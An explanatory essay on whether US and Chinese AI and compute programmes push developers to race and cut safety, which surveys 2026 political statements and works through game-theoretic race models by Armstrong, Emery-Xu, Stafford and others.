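# How Rival Countries' AI and Supercomputing Programmes Affect the Incentive to Race

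## What a rival's programme can change, and how one would know

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians and executives, especially American ones, often describe them as rivals in a race. People who want AI built quickly point to what the other country is building. It is harder to establish whether a rival's AI projects and computing power speed up development and push safety aside, and whether public reports about those projects make these effects better or worse.

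In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the US company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of its US competitors OpenAI and xAI backed him. They wanted pacing, which means continuing to develop AI, but deliberately more slowly than possible. President Donald Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that nothing else would matter if China pulled away (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Chinese advisers did not want to slow down either. Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong in December that "development is paramount" (Free Press Journal, India).

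### Compute, developers and leads

Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that for at least a decade developers have been able to turn more data and compute into steadily better models. This is the main reason why compute can indicate a country's AI strength. Compute is also a practical measure because chips are physical goods, which outsiders can try to count and governments can try to withhold. Bessent reasoned this way when he told Congress that AI runs on advanced chips, in which the US leads, and that other countries should not get them (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). Government limits on selling such chips, or the tools for making them, are called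 export controls.

Compute is still a rough measure of a country's AI capability. Rendall and colleagues remark that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". Some people use electricity as a measure instead, but Qian, who studies China's AI development at the research organisation GovAI, argues that it is a poor substitute. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but it lacks the advanced chips and memory needed to turn the extra power into useful compute. A developer short of chips can also improve its models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Three US security agencies said in September 2026 that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models. And a country's total compute does not show how the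 owners divide it between training new models and serving customers.

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time. A lead is how far one side is ahead. It can be measured in months, as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, or as the ratio of the two sides' compute. A country with five times its rival's compute might be six months ahead or eighteen, depending on how effectively each side uses its chips.

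People act on the lead they believe exists, which may differ from the measured one. Qian writes that Chinese models have trailed American ones by months on general tests of ability, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up. When Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

### Why two careful developers might both hurry

Much of the worry about racing rests on the safety–speed trade-off, in which precautions slow a developer down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this trade-off in a statement covered by Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said that monitoring, and the written safety cases OpenAI now prepares before major training runs, do slow the company down. Some precautions are still in a developer's own interest. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, pointed out that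 a developer whose product enables a damaging cyberattack faces massive legal liability.

Where the trade-off does hold, it can set off a race to the bottom, in which each side cuts precautions because the other does or may. A government can stop such a race among its own firms by binding them all to one rule, but it cannot bind firms abroad, which is why Rendall and colleagues think an international race is harder to control.

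Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, often analyses situations like this with a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In an invented example, developers A and B each decide to work carefully or fast. If only one works fast, that one finishes first; if they choose alike, each has an even chance of finishing first. A careful winner has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a fast winner has a 30% chance. Each developer values its own safe success at 100, the rival's at 20, and a disaster, which hits both, at 0.

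If both are careful, each can expect 0.9 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 20) = 54. If A alone works fast, A can expect 0.7 × 100 = 70 and B 0.7 × 20 = 14. If both work fast, each can expect 0.7 × 60 = 42. Each cell in the table lists A's result first.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 54, 54 | 14, 70 |
| A fast | 70, 14 | 42, 42 |

A does better by working fast whether B is careful (70 against 54) or fast (42 against 14). B faces the same payoffs, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to work fast, although both would do better if both were careful. With no rival, A would choose care, which would bring 90 against 70 for working fast. A therefore works fast because it has a rival, and news about how that rival is working would not change its choice.

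That last result depends on how badly A wants B not to win. In models of this kind, enmity is how much worse a rival's success is for you than your own, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as disaster). Here it is 0.8. Rendall and colleagues quote three writers on AI strategy, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that officials may follow the logic of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". That logic implies an enmity of 1 or more.

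If it is lowered to 0.2, the rival's safe success is worth 80. Two careful developers can then expect 81 each and two fast ones 63 each. If only one works fast, it can expect 70 and the other 56. There are now two equilibria, one in which both are careful and one in which both are fast. A does better by working fast if it thinks the probability that B will work fast is above 11/18, or about 61 per cent. Even a false press report would therefore be enough to make a careful A hurry if it raised A's estimate from 50 to 70 per cent.

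The example also assumes that a fast developer always beats a careful one. The table sets decisiveness, which is how surely a small advantage in performance wins the race, at the maximum. If a fast developer beats a careful one only 60 times in 100, A does better with care even at the original enmity of 0.8, by 54 to about 49 against a careful rival and by about 44 to 42 against a fast one. So competition between two countries does not by itself determine whether they will cut precautions.

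### How a foreign programme reaches a developer's decisions

A programme in Shenzhen can affect a training run in California only if someone learns of it and acts. This can happen in at least five ways.

A rival's programme affects the incentive to race most directly through the developer's own fear of losing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rules out a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Executives learn about foreign competitors mainly from the models those competitors release, technical papers and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). There is a delay, called the observation lag, between a rival's internal progress and the moment others can see it, and during that time an anxious executive has to guess how far the rival has got.

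Governments act by funding projects and giving orders. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Officials can draw on intelligence services, which may see inside a foreign project before it releases a model. These services publish little of what they find, though the agencies' statement on distillation was an exception. Officials also learn from companies, which have a stake in how threatening a rival appears and may benefit from alarm they raised themselves. Rendall and colleagues liken the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign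 threat.

A foreign programme can also weaken regulation without any money being spent. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, argued in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would lose the country its edge over China. Legislators seldom have the technical staff to check such a claim and rely heavily on hearings, lobbyists and the press. The argument also applies to more than safety rules. Trump warned in August that local opposition to data centres could give China the upper hand, and a planning permit granted for that reason would add compute without changing any safety precaution.

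Investors see the same prices, benchmark scores and headlines as the public. After the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody may download and run), OpenAI's head of strategic forecasting said that such models could undermine the business of the leading developers, according to Inc. Russia. The effect on the incentive to race is unclear. Investors might demand faster progress to stay ahead of a cheap competitor, or they might decide that the lead is not worth paying for and withhold funding.

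Staff are the last and least studied route. Engineers who believe they are serving their country in a contest may work longer hours and object less to a shortened test. However, Inc. Russia reports that 1,178 employees of leading AI companies have publicly signed a letter asking the US government to support international means of slowing frontier AI if the need arises. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies take more interest in the practice once they hear of it. Staff follow the press like everyone else, but unlike most outsiders, they also know how careful their employer is.

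### Pace, safety and cause

Talk of a race tends to run together three questions that need separate answers.

Useful signs of whether the pace has risen are the time between one model and the next, the rate at which benchmark scores climb, and the compute that developers bring into use. Public declarations are poor signs. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused the American firms that asked for a slowdown of accelerating their own work on computing power and new models at the same time. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but it is right that one has to look at conduct.

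Evidence that safety was cut would include shorter testing before release, a smaller share of staff and compute for safety work, and abandoned rules or promises. Safety and pace can change separately. A developer that doubles its compute may go faster with every precaution intact, and a legislature may repeal a testing rule that had never slowed anyone. Talk of a race also does not prove that precautions fell. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that in late September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the large developers on internal controls and outside audits, and at the White House event described a contest with a winner, a loser and probably no second place.

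The hardest of the three questions is whether the foreign programme was the cause, because American developers also compete with one another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and explains their hurry without reference to China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's racing induces other firms to race. Amodei blames "commercial incentives" for the race to the bottom. He attributes the faster progress since mid-2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which would speed up even a developer with no competitors.

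A foreign programme changed a developer's decision only if the developer would have acted differently without it, or without knowing of it. Timing helps to test this, because a decision made before the developer heard of the programme cannot be a response to it. Comparing developers also helps, since the firms and agencies that face the foreign rival most directly should react most. Internal records of the reasons people gave before they had to defend the decision in public are better evidence than the public defence.

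A country may also race because of a belief about a rival's programme that the programme itself does not support. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than AGI) at all. They cite Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations tied to the United States have built and promoted almost all of that story. They add that if the story takes hold, China may feel compelled to race, in which case a story that was false at first would become true.

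### What each kind of evidence is good for

A formal model shows what follows from a set of assumptions and which of them the result depends on. For example, changing only the level of enmity gave the two developers a second equilibrium. The model does not measure how much enmity there is in Washington or Beijing.

Experiments come closest to showing whether a rival's programme causes a change in behaviour. A researcher can tell one group of players how strong the rival is, withhold that information from another group, and compare what they do. But the players have little at stake and don't answer to shareholders or an army. Simulation games with experienced officials are more realistic, but they involve few sessions, and many things vary at once. Opinion surveys record what people say they favour, which is weak evidence of what a company does under pressure.

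Historical cases involve real stakes, and once archives open, researchers can compare what leaders knew and feared about a rival with the rival's actual programme. But there are few such cases, and historians tend to pick the dramatic ones. The best-known cases concern weapons, which governments ordered and paid for, whereas private companies with paying customers build most frontier AI.

The record of 2025 and 2026 concerns the right technology and the right people, but most of it consists of public statements by interested parties, and the internal papers are still closed. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* noted that Chinese state media called the American proposal for a slowdown "self-serving" in the same week that a Chinese standards body warned of the same danger Amodei had cited. Someone who read only the editorials would misjudge how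 worried Beijing was.

Estimates of a country's lead help researchers judge how long it could slow down before its rival caught up, but not whether it would slow down. Studies of news reporting can trace what the public and officials read about a foreign programme and whether their opinions then changed. To learn whether the effect extended to decisions about when to train a model or how long to test it, researchers would need access that developers rarely give.

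## Models of a single race: does knowing a rival's strength make it more dangerous?

The two developers in the invented example were equally strong, and each had to guess only how carefully the other was working. Real rivals differ in strength, and most news about a foreign programme concerns its strength, such as how many chips the country has or how well its best model performs. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman examined the effect of such knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. They found, surprisingly, that the more teams know about each other's strength and their own, the greater the danger. If so, accurate news about a rival is an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information becomes known.

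In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model and concluded that knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous only when a competitor with a small advantage nearly always wins. The two papers share most of their assumptions, so one can trace the source of their disagreement.

### A race that the highest score wins

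In the 2013 model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

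A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e (where e is enmity), and a disaster at 0.

Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so a capability gap of one is in effect a lead just large enough to offset full precautions. If full precautions would delay a project by six months, a three-month lead over the rival is a capability gap of 0.5. The number µ sets how widely teams' capabilities can differ. Skipping precautions can make up for almost any shortage of talent or compute when µ is small, but it seldom decides the race when µ is large.

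Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium in three situations.

**No team knows any team's capability, including its own.** The teams have no basis for choosing differently, so they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing raises its payoff by s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is εes/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team is less safe by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the expected gain equals the expected loss, so s = µ/(ne), capped at 1.

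**Each team knows only its own capability, x.** Suppose two teams choose their safety levels by the same rule, s(x), and the more capable team always has the higher score. A team with capability x wins with probability x/µ, so cutting safety by ε lowers its expected payoff by εx/µ. The cut also lets it overtake a slightly more capable rival. Scores rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′, where s′ is the slope of the rule, so the team's chance of winning rises by ε/((1 − s′)µ). Each unit of that probability is worth es, as before. Setting the loss equal to the gain gives x(1 − s′) = es, so s = x/(1 + e). For n teams, s = x/(1 + (n − 1)e), again capped at 1.

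**Everybody knows everybody's capability.** Now only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth roughly s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore gives up if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is at least e.

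The probability of disaster is an average over all possible random draws of capabilities. In the table, k = 1 + (n − 1)e.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk, low µ | Disaster risk, high µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(ne) | 1 − µ/(ne), if µ < ne | 0 |
| Own capability | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k), if µ < k | kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − µ/((n + 1)e), if µ < e | 1 − µ/((n + 1)e) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/((n + 1)eµⁿ) |

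### Two races with opposite answers

Suppose two bitter rivals have e = 1 and µ = 2, so their capabilities can differ a good deal. If neither knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses safety s = 2/(2 × 1) = 1, and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/2. The abler of two random teams has an average capability of two-thirds of µ, or 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If all capabilities are public, the last formula gives a risk of 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12.

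When the rivals are less hostile and the race is more sensitive to corner-cutting, with e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it knows neither side's capability. If each knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/1.5, and the winner's safety averages 2/9. If both capabilities are public, the gap between them averages a third of µ, or 1/6, and the leader's safety averages 1/3.

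| Race between two teams | Risk, no information | Risk, private | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Ignorance is safest in both races, but public knowledge is worse than private knowledge in one and better in the other.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, because it expects to lose. A leader that knows every team's capability takes risks when the runner-up is close, however strong both are. Suppose the two capabilities in the bitter race are 1.9 and 1.8. If the leader knows only its own capability, it feels secure and chooses a safety level of 95 per cent. If it also knows its rival's, it chooses only 10 per cent.

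In the milder race, no team is strong enough to feel secure. Even the most capable team possible, with a capability of 0.5, chooses a safety level of only 33 per cent if it cannot see its rival's capability. If the two teams' capabilities are 0.45 and 0.05, the leader chooses 30 per cent because it cannot know that it is far ahead. If it knew the gap, it would choose 80 per cent.

As µ grows, the harm from public knowledge increasingly outweighs the benefit. Under private knowledge, a race is dangerous only when every team is weak at once, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. Under public knowledge, it is enough for two teams to be close in strength, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ. With two teams and e = 1, raising µ from 2 to 10 cuts the risk from 33 to 1.3 per cent under private knowledge, but only from 42 to 9.7 per cent under public knowledge.

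The formulas also show that public knowledge is the safer kind until µ reaches 5/3 at an enmity of 0.5, and until about 1.44 at an enmity of 0.9. At an enmity of 1 it is never safer. The 2013 abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know is therefore too sweeping, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper. They suggest that teams share more when capability counts for little and enmity is low, and otherwise keep what they know to themselves. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

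Adding competitors usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own strength. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, because the strongest of five teams is seldom weak.

### Adding luck

A hair's breadth decides the 2013 race. If one score is higher by a millionth, that team wins for certain, and in the public case everyone knows it. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the capabilities, the safety levels and the payoffs but limit the race to two states and let the less capable one win sometimes. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, state 1 wins with probability

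exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

Economists call this a logistic contest, where m is the decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches the 2013 model, in which the higher score always wins. If two states are equally capable and one cuts its safety by 0.1, that state wins 52 or 53 times in 100 at m = 1, about 65 times at m = 6, and about 95 times at m = 30.

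Their first three propositions give the equilibrium in each information case. F(c) is the probability that a randomly drawn capability plus the luck of the race falls below c.

With no information, both states choose a safety level of s = µ/(2e[F(µ) − F(0)]), capped at 1. Without luck, the bracketed term equals 1 and the formula matches the one from 2013. Luck spreads F out, which makes the bracketed term smaller, so states choose more safety. At µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the values in the paper's main illustration, the disaster risk is 20 per cent without luck, about 12 per cent at m = 10 and about 1 per cent at m = 5.

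When each state knows only its own capability, a state of capability x chooses a level of safety equal to the area under the curve F(c)ᵉ up to x, divided by F(x)ᵉ. As before, more capable states are more careful.

With public information there is exactly one equilibrium (Proposition 3), but it has no simple formula except in the limit or when the two states are equally capable. In the equal case, the payoffs give a safety level of s = 2/(em). At e = 0.9, such rivals choose 11 per cent safety at m = 20, 37 per cent at m = 6, and complete safety once m is below about 2.2, whereas in the 2013 model they abandon safety entirely.

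Disclosure then leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut their precautions to win if they discover they are close. Solving the public case at e = 1 and m = 6 for three different gaps shows both effects.

| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk | Risk without luck (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
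| 0.5 | 58% | 23% | 71% | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 82% | 19% | 0% |

Luck makes a close race much less dangerous, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. It makes a lopsided race somewhat more dangerous, because a reckless laggard now wins occasionally. Most of the 19 per cent in the last row comes from these wins. At this level of enmity, the leader becomes more careful on seeing a wide gap, but the laggard does not.

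Emery-Xu and his co-authors prove that in the no-information and private-information cases, risk rises with decisiveness wherever there is any risk. For the public-information case, they prove only that risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in a coin toss. They also find that no information is always at least as safe as private information. Whether private or public information is safer depends on m. In their illustration, private information is more dangerous when m is below 6, and public information is more dangerous when m is above 6.

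Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain the crossing by how fast the danger fades in each case as luck plays a larger part. Under public information, the danger lies in near-ties, where a small cut in safety greatly raises the chance of winning, but even a little luck reduces that advantage. A state with private information never knows whether it is in a near-tie, so a little luck hardly changes its choice. In a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they conclude that disclosure is better in the early, uncertain stages of development. They add that leading AI laboratories regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict.

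### Does luck really reverse the result?

The reversal depends on the formula for private information, which fails a simple check. As µ shrinks towards zero, all capabilities become equal and everyone knows it, so the three information cases become the same game and must have the same answer. In this limit, with e = 1, the no-information and public-information formulas both give s = 2/m, but the private-information formula gives about 1.39/m. It therefore makes states with private information look more reckless than their payoffs imply.

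The error is large enough to change whether public or private information is more dangerous. At e = 1, µ = 1.5 and m = 4, the risk under public information is about 37 per cent. Working out each state's best choice directly from the payoffs gives a risk of only about 28 per cent under private information. Public information is therefore more dangerous at these values, even though the race is far from decisive. The published formula instead gives about 39 per cent under private information, which matches the paper's claim about races of low decisiveness.

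A result for one set of values may not hold for every race, and public knowledge remains safer in the milder of the two 2013 races. But the crossing at m = 6 is not a reliable guide to when governments should disclose what they have.

At the values used in the illustration, µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5 per cent under both private and public information. Because the two risks are almost equal at this point, small changes in the calculation determine which curve is higher.

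The effect of luck is better supported. Near-equal rivals have less reason to cut safety when the result is uncertain, and this follows from the public case, which the error does not affect. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result with a different model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing for it, and racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Greater uncertainty about the technology widens the range of conditions in which a pause serves a state's own interest. However, the paper repeats the 2013 claim about information hazards without the later qualification.

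The two papers' results differ partly because of the role of luck, which makes a close race less frightening, and partly because of a faulty formula, which makes ignorance of the rival look worse than it is. Enmity and µ matter more to the choice between secrecy and openness than the later paper suggests.

### How well the assumptions fit national AI programmes

#### What the rivals know

In both models, the race is safest when competitors don't know their own capability, but this is also the least realistic case today. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. After a decade of scaling up, developers have a fair idea of what the next large training run will produce. A government can't restore their earlier ignorance by suppressing news about a rival's data centres.

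That leaves the private and public cases, and the United States and China are somewhere between them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) observes that AI research has gone from very open to much more secretive, so people with only public information are likely to have a flawed picture. Yet rivals can test each other's released models and try to count each other's chips. The public case in the race models is stricter, since each side must know the other's exact capability and know that its own is known to the other. A newspaper estimate of China's chip stock does not meet this standard, because it may change one side's guess without the other side knowing.

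One side can also know more than the other. Chinese companies have released strong models that anybody can download and study, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. Neither paper models a race in which only one side knows its rival's strength.

#### Whether a small lead wins

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Frontier AI has features of both. Each generation of models builds on the last, and performance improves fairly predictably with compute, which suggests high decisiveness. If progress is fast enough for AI to help build its successor, as Amodei describes, a small lead could grow. Distillation has the opposite effect because it helps followers catch up.

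Leaders' beliefs about how decisive the race is may matter more than how decisive it actually is. Emery-Xu and his co-authors warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can raise risk. A state might even cut corners when it doubts that the race is decisive, because it thinks its rival believes the race is.

#### One prize

In both models, much as in Trump's view, the race ends when one side gets the technology. Roussel and his co-authors note that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have challenged the idea that the winner gains a decisive advantage. If two countries can both get powerful AI a few months apart, second place is still worth a good deal, which in the models means that enmity is low.

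*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model a promise by the winner to give away part of its gains. If the winner pledges half, and rivals regard the causes that receive the money as half as bad as a disaster, enmity shrinks by a third, for example from 0.9 to 0.6. With everything public and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety then rises from 33 to 50 per cent. Bova and colleagues had companies in mind, and a pledge between governments would be harder to enforce, but the same calculation applies to anything that leaves the loser with a larger share of the prize.

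#### A disaster that hits everyone equally

In both models, a disaster leaves every side with a payoff of 0, whoever caused it. Emery-Xu and his co-authors defend this assumption by citing some atomic scientists' fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have been equally bad for every state. The assumption fits a loss of control over superintelligence better than it fits a smaller accident. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that a setback affects only the developer responsible, and that only developers that skip precautions can lose their gains. When a developer bears the damage alone, it has more reason to be careful and its rival has less reason to worry about how it behaves.

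Countries may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this, a state that is less concerned about disasters cuts its precautions, and its more cautious rival responds by cutting some of its own. They suppose that democracies are more cautious, by analogy with research on military casualties, which is weak evidence for a claim about AI laboratories.

Enmity already reflects how much worse a leader considers disaster than defeat. Suppose victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and disaster −1. Defeat is then halfway between the other two, so enmity is 0.5 under both papers' definitions. If disaster is worth −4, enmity falls to 0.2. Roussel and colleagues argue that losing control of AI is seen as increasingly harmful, citing expert statements and opinion polls. If governments share that view, the risk falls in every information case, and openness is safer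 than secrecy over a wider range of µ. At an enmity of 0.2, public knowledge is safer than private until µ reaches about 2.5.

The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is more doubtful, because a country that comes second will still have trained and tested powerful systems. The 2023 paper therefore counts the loser's precautions too, for up to half of overall safety. This makes the race more dangerous, because each side's precautions slow only itself but protect both. With no information, e = 0.9 and the two sides' precautions counting equally, each state cuts its safety by 45 per cent. At µ = 1.44 and without luck, that raises the risk from 20 to 56 per cent.

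#### Fixed budgets and single teams

Neither model covers whether a rival's programme speeds up development overall. Capability is assigned at random, and states choose only how much of it to give up for safety. They can't respond to news of a rival by building more data centres or by leaving the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses pace more directly, with a model in which firms divide resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of a critical number of firms and lowers it on the other. A subsidy justified by a foreign threat could therefore speed up AI with or without making it more dangerous.

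Treating each country as one team is also a simplification. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed and raises the risk. In a country with several frontier developers, some of the danger would remain even if the foreign rival disappeared.

#### One choice, made once

Both papers have each side set its safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the result of teams repeatedly trimming their precautions in response to one another, but they do not model the steps. In real programmes, a company can delay a training run, watch what its rival does and change its plans. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that questions about observing and coordinating with a rival over time cannot arise in a static race. A static race also has no observation lag, which *Cooperating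 against Catastrophe* (2026) includes in its model. Seeing the rival in a one-off race can only tell a developer how hard it must compete, but in a continuing race it also lets the developer slow down on condition that the rival does the same.

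## Models of a race over time: the size of the gap and the delay in seeing it

Long before anyone modelled an AI race, economists studied how patent races between companies unfold over time. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole in 1983, and Harris and Vickers in 1987, found that the gap between competitors affects how hard they work. Research costs money and only the first company to finish gets the patent, so a company that can see it is far behind may give up, and the leader can then slow down. When two companies are close, either could still win, so both speed up. The company behind has more reason to carry on if it can overtake the leader, for example by working faster before the leader notices.

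If national AI programmes behaved like this, news that a rival was far behind would slow both countries down, and news that it was close would speed both up. But in patent races the loser wastes only its research budget. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* points out that research in those models creates no danger that the competitors share.

### When a laggard gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, added a disaster that harms both sides. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology, and each can see how much the other knows. Knowledge has three levels, and in every period each state has a fixed chance of moving up one. A state can wait or deploy any version it knows how to build. More capable versions are more likely to win the race, but a state least understands the newest version it can build. Deploying the simple version is highly risky for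 a state at the first level but fairly safe for one at the second. At the third level, a state can win without any risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e (where e is enmity), and a disaster gives both −1.

The laggard therefore has to choose between waiting and gambling. Suppose an attempt with the simple version causes a disaster 1 time in 100 if the leader makes it and 11 times in 100 if the laggard does, as in one of the paper's illustrations. Either side's attempt ends the race, by a win or a disaster, 13 times in 100, so the leader wins on 12 attempts in 100 and the laggard on only 2. Suppose also that new knowledge comes so slowly that one of these attempts will almost certainly end the race before it arrives.

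If the laggard waits, the leader ends the race and the laggard's expected payoff is −(12e + 1)/13. If the laggard's own attempt ends the race, its expected payoff is −11/13. It therefore deploys if 12e + 1 is more than 11, or when enmity (e) is above about 0.83. At an enmity of 0.8 it waits, and the risk of disaster is about 8 per cent. At 0.9 it deploys, each side is equally likely to end the race, and the risk rises to 46 per cent. If the laggard then caught up, both states would use the simple version, and the risk would fall back to about 8 per cent.

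A laggard with little chance of winning even by gambling will wait, however hostile it is. The most dangerous rival is therefore a hostile one that is behind but still has a real chance. This complicates the idea that a large lead brings safety, because a leader that holds its rival back may keep it in the position where gambling is worthwhile. Stafford et al. suggest that other countries could sometimes make the world safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull further ahead, but they would rather reduce enmity, because doing so never raises the risk in their model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found a fear of falling behind among people who played a simple AI race.

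Making the technology safer can raise the overall risk of disaster. In another of the paper's illustrations, enmity is 0.3, and the simple version carries a 5 per cent risk for a state at the second level. If deploying the newest version a state can build carries a 25 per cent risk, both states wait while one is ahead and use the simple version if they draw level. The overall risk is then about 4 per cent. If safety research cuts the 25 per cent to 15, both states deploy their newest version at once, and the overall risk rises to about 16 per cent. Even a cut to 5 per cent would leave the overall risk slightly above 5 per cent. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using their newest versions already, so safety research is more likely to help them.

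In a draft paper, Stafford and colleagues report that their main results also hold with more than two states, and when a disaster mainly harms the state that causes it. The model assumes that knowledge grows at a fixed rate, so it covers whether a rival makes a state less careful but not whether a rival speeds up research.

### Pacing behind a safety threshold

In *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, a developer that stops can never start again. Their second paper of 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets developers slow down, pause and speed up whenever they like.

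Two developers each choose a speed between zero and some maximum. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed fraction g of that maximum speed. This progress sets a safety threshold, the level of capability that people can handle without risk. If the leading developer goes above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters strike, depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, so the follower adds no danger.

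Racing makes a developer's own profits grow at rate a and its rival's shrink at rate b. Developers discount future profits at rate r. Pacing in this model means moving along the threshold at speed g. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant h anywhere above the threshold. Two level developers at the threshold can then expect the following, in years of current profits:

- if both pace forever, 1/(r − g(a − b));
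- if both race forever, 1/(r − a + b + h).

If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is worth more than pacing, and no agreement to pace can last. If h is between that value and (1 − g)a, pacing is worth more, but both pacing and racing are equilibria. If h is above (1 − g)a, pacing is the only equilibrium, provided that each developer can see the other's progress immediately.

With the paper's illustrative values, and its unit of time read as four years, racing raises a developer's profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 25 per cent. Future profits lose value at 75 per cent a year, and safety improves at half the maximum speed. The two cut-offs are then 12.5 and 25 per cent a year. At a hazard of 20 per cent a year, pacing is worth 1.60 years of current profits and racing 1.43, so both developers would rather pace. They may still race, because if the rival is going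 to race anyway, its models will be above the threshold and slowing down won't reduce the danger.

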